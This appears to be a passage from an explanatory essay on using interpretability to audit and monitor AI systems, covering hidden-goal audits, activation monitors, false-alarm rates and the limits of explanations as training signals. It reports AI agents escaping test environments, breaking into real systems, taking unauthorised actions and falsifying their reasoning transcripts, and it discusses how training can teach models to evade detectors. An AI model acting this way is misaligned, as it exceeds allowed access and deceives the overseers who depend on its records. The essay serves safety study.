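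Auditors with the descriptions could succeed without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But these auditors didn't find significantly more of the individual habits, and descriptions of a later layer didn't mention reward models. When auditors could search just the part of the data that contained the invented study, they usually found it almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help. Szablewski and colleagues' experiments suggest that the planted goal may also have been easier to find than one that developed naturally.

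Investigators of real incidents have sometimes had to work without these tools. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* how two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

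According to Henry, nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone examined the model's activations, and METR couldn't query the main model involved. Henry thinks this shows why investigators need to see inside models, which seems reasonable because the transcripts were partly unreliable. But a simpler tool might have prevented the incident. OpenAI said the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time.

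Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced its decisions. An investigator can try to answer those questions for one incident without a complete account of the model.

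### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor has to work on a huge number of cases, and people can check only a few of its alarms. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described its activations at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

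The same method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. At that rate, a monitor would flag 40,000 of every million sessions. If only one of those million involved sabotage, almost every alarm would be false.

It could also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, probably because they covered only 50 positions in a response thousands of tokens long. Describing every position would help, but it would take far more computation than producing the response, because each description can run to hundreds of tokens.

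Companies already use monitors that need less compute. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that classify activations to detect misuse. Anthropic's are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's are meant to detect help with cyberattacks. Neither company designed its probes to detect misalignment. In Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method.

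OpenAI also classifies activations in its new monitoring system, according to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*. The post warns that information in a model's activations is useful for safety only if it improves on simpler checks of the model's behaviour. It mentions probes that performed worse on larger models and harder tasks.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more generally that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

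### What each use demands

| Use | What the explanation must get right | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for an investigator | Something worth checking in one case | The investigator wastes time |
| Monitor | Signs of most kinds of misbehaviour, with few false alarms | Misbehaviour goes unnoticed, or false alarms overwhelm the reviewers |
| Training signal | Any kind of misbehaviour that training might produce | Training favours misbehaviour that the explanation misses |
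| Guarantee | Every way the failure could happen | People trust an unsafe agent |

An explanation has to be much more complete to be used as a training signal than in a monitor, because training can teach a model to evade a detector. Suppose there are a thousand ways to cheat on a task and an explanation reveals 999 of them. If an agent picks one at random, a monitor that uses the explanation will catch it 99.9% of the time. But if developers train the agent with a penalty for those 999, it may learn to reliably use the last one.

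Something similar may already happen in unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in models trained to unlearn facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, so developers could easily have concluded that the training had worked. An incomplete explanation of the models was enough to cast doubt on that conclusion, but developers would need a much better explanation to train a model that had forgotten the facts.

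In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that developers who detect misalignment may have no good way to fix it. He hopes to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, then train it on those predictions. For instance, an explanation of why a model is accurate might show that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Wu and Hilton prefer estimates that don't depend on a search, for a similar reason. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. An estimate that doesn't need a search might let developers reduce the chance of a failure before anyone has found an input that causes it.

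Developers currently release models without a guarantee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It bases this on experience with earlier models, evidence about how training can produce misalignment, and an assessment of the models themselves. It also argues that the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts is low, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Hilton's model that waits for 2032 would have this kind of misalignment.

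Without a guarantee, developers can combine several imperfect safeguards. If three monitors each miss one case in ten and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one case in a thousand. Independence, which ARC also assumed for its three conditions, is particularly doubtful when an agent is trying to avoid detection. A trick that hides a plan from one monitor of the agent's activations may well hide it from another, so developers would probably gain more by pairing such a monitor with one that checks the agent's actions.
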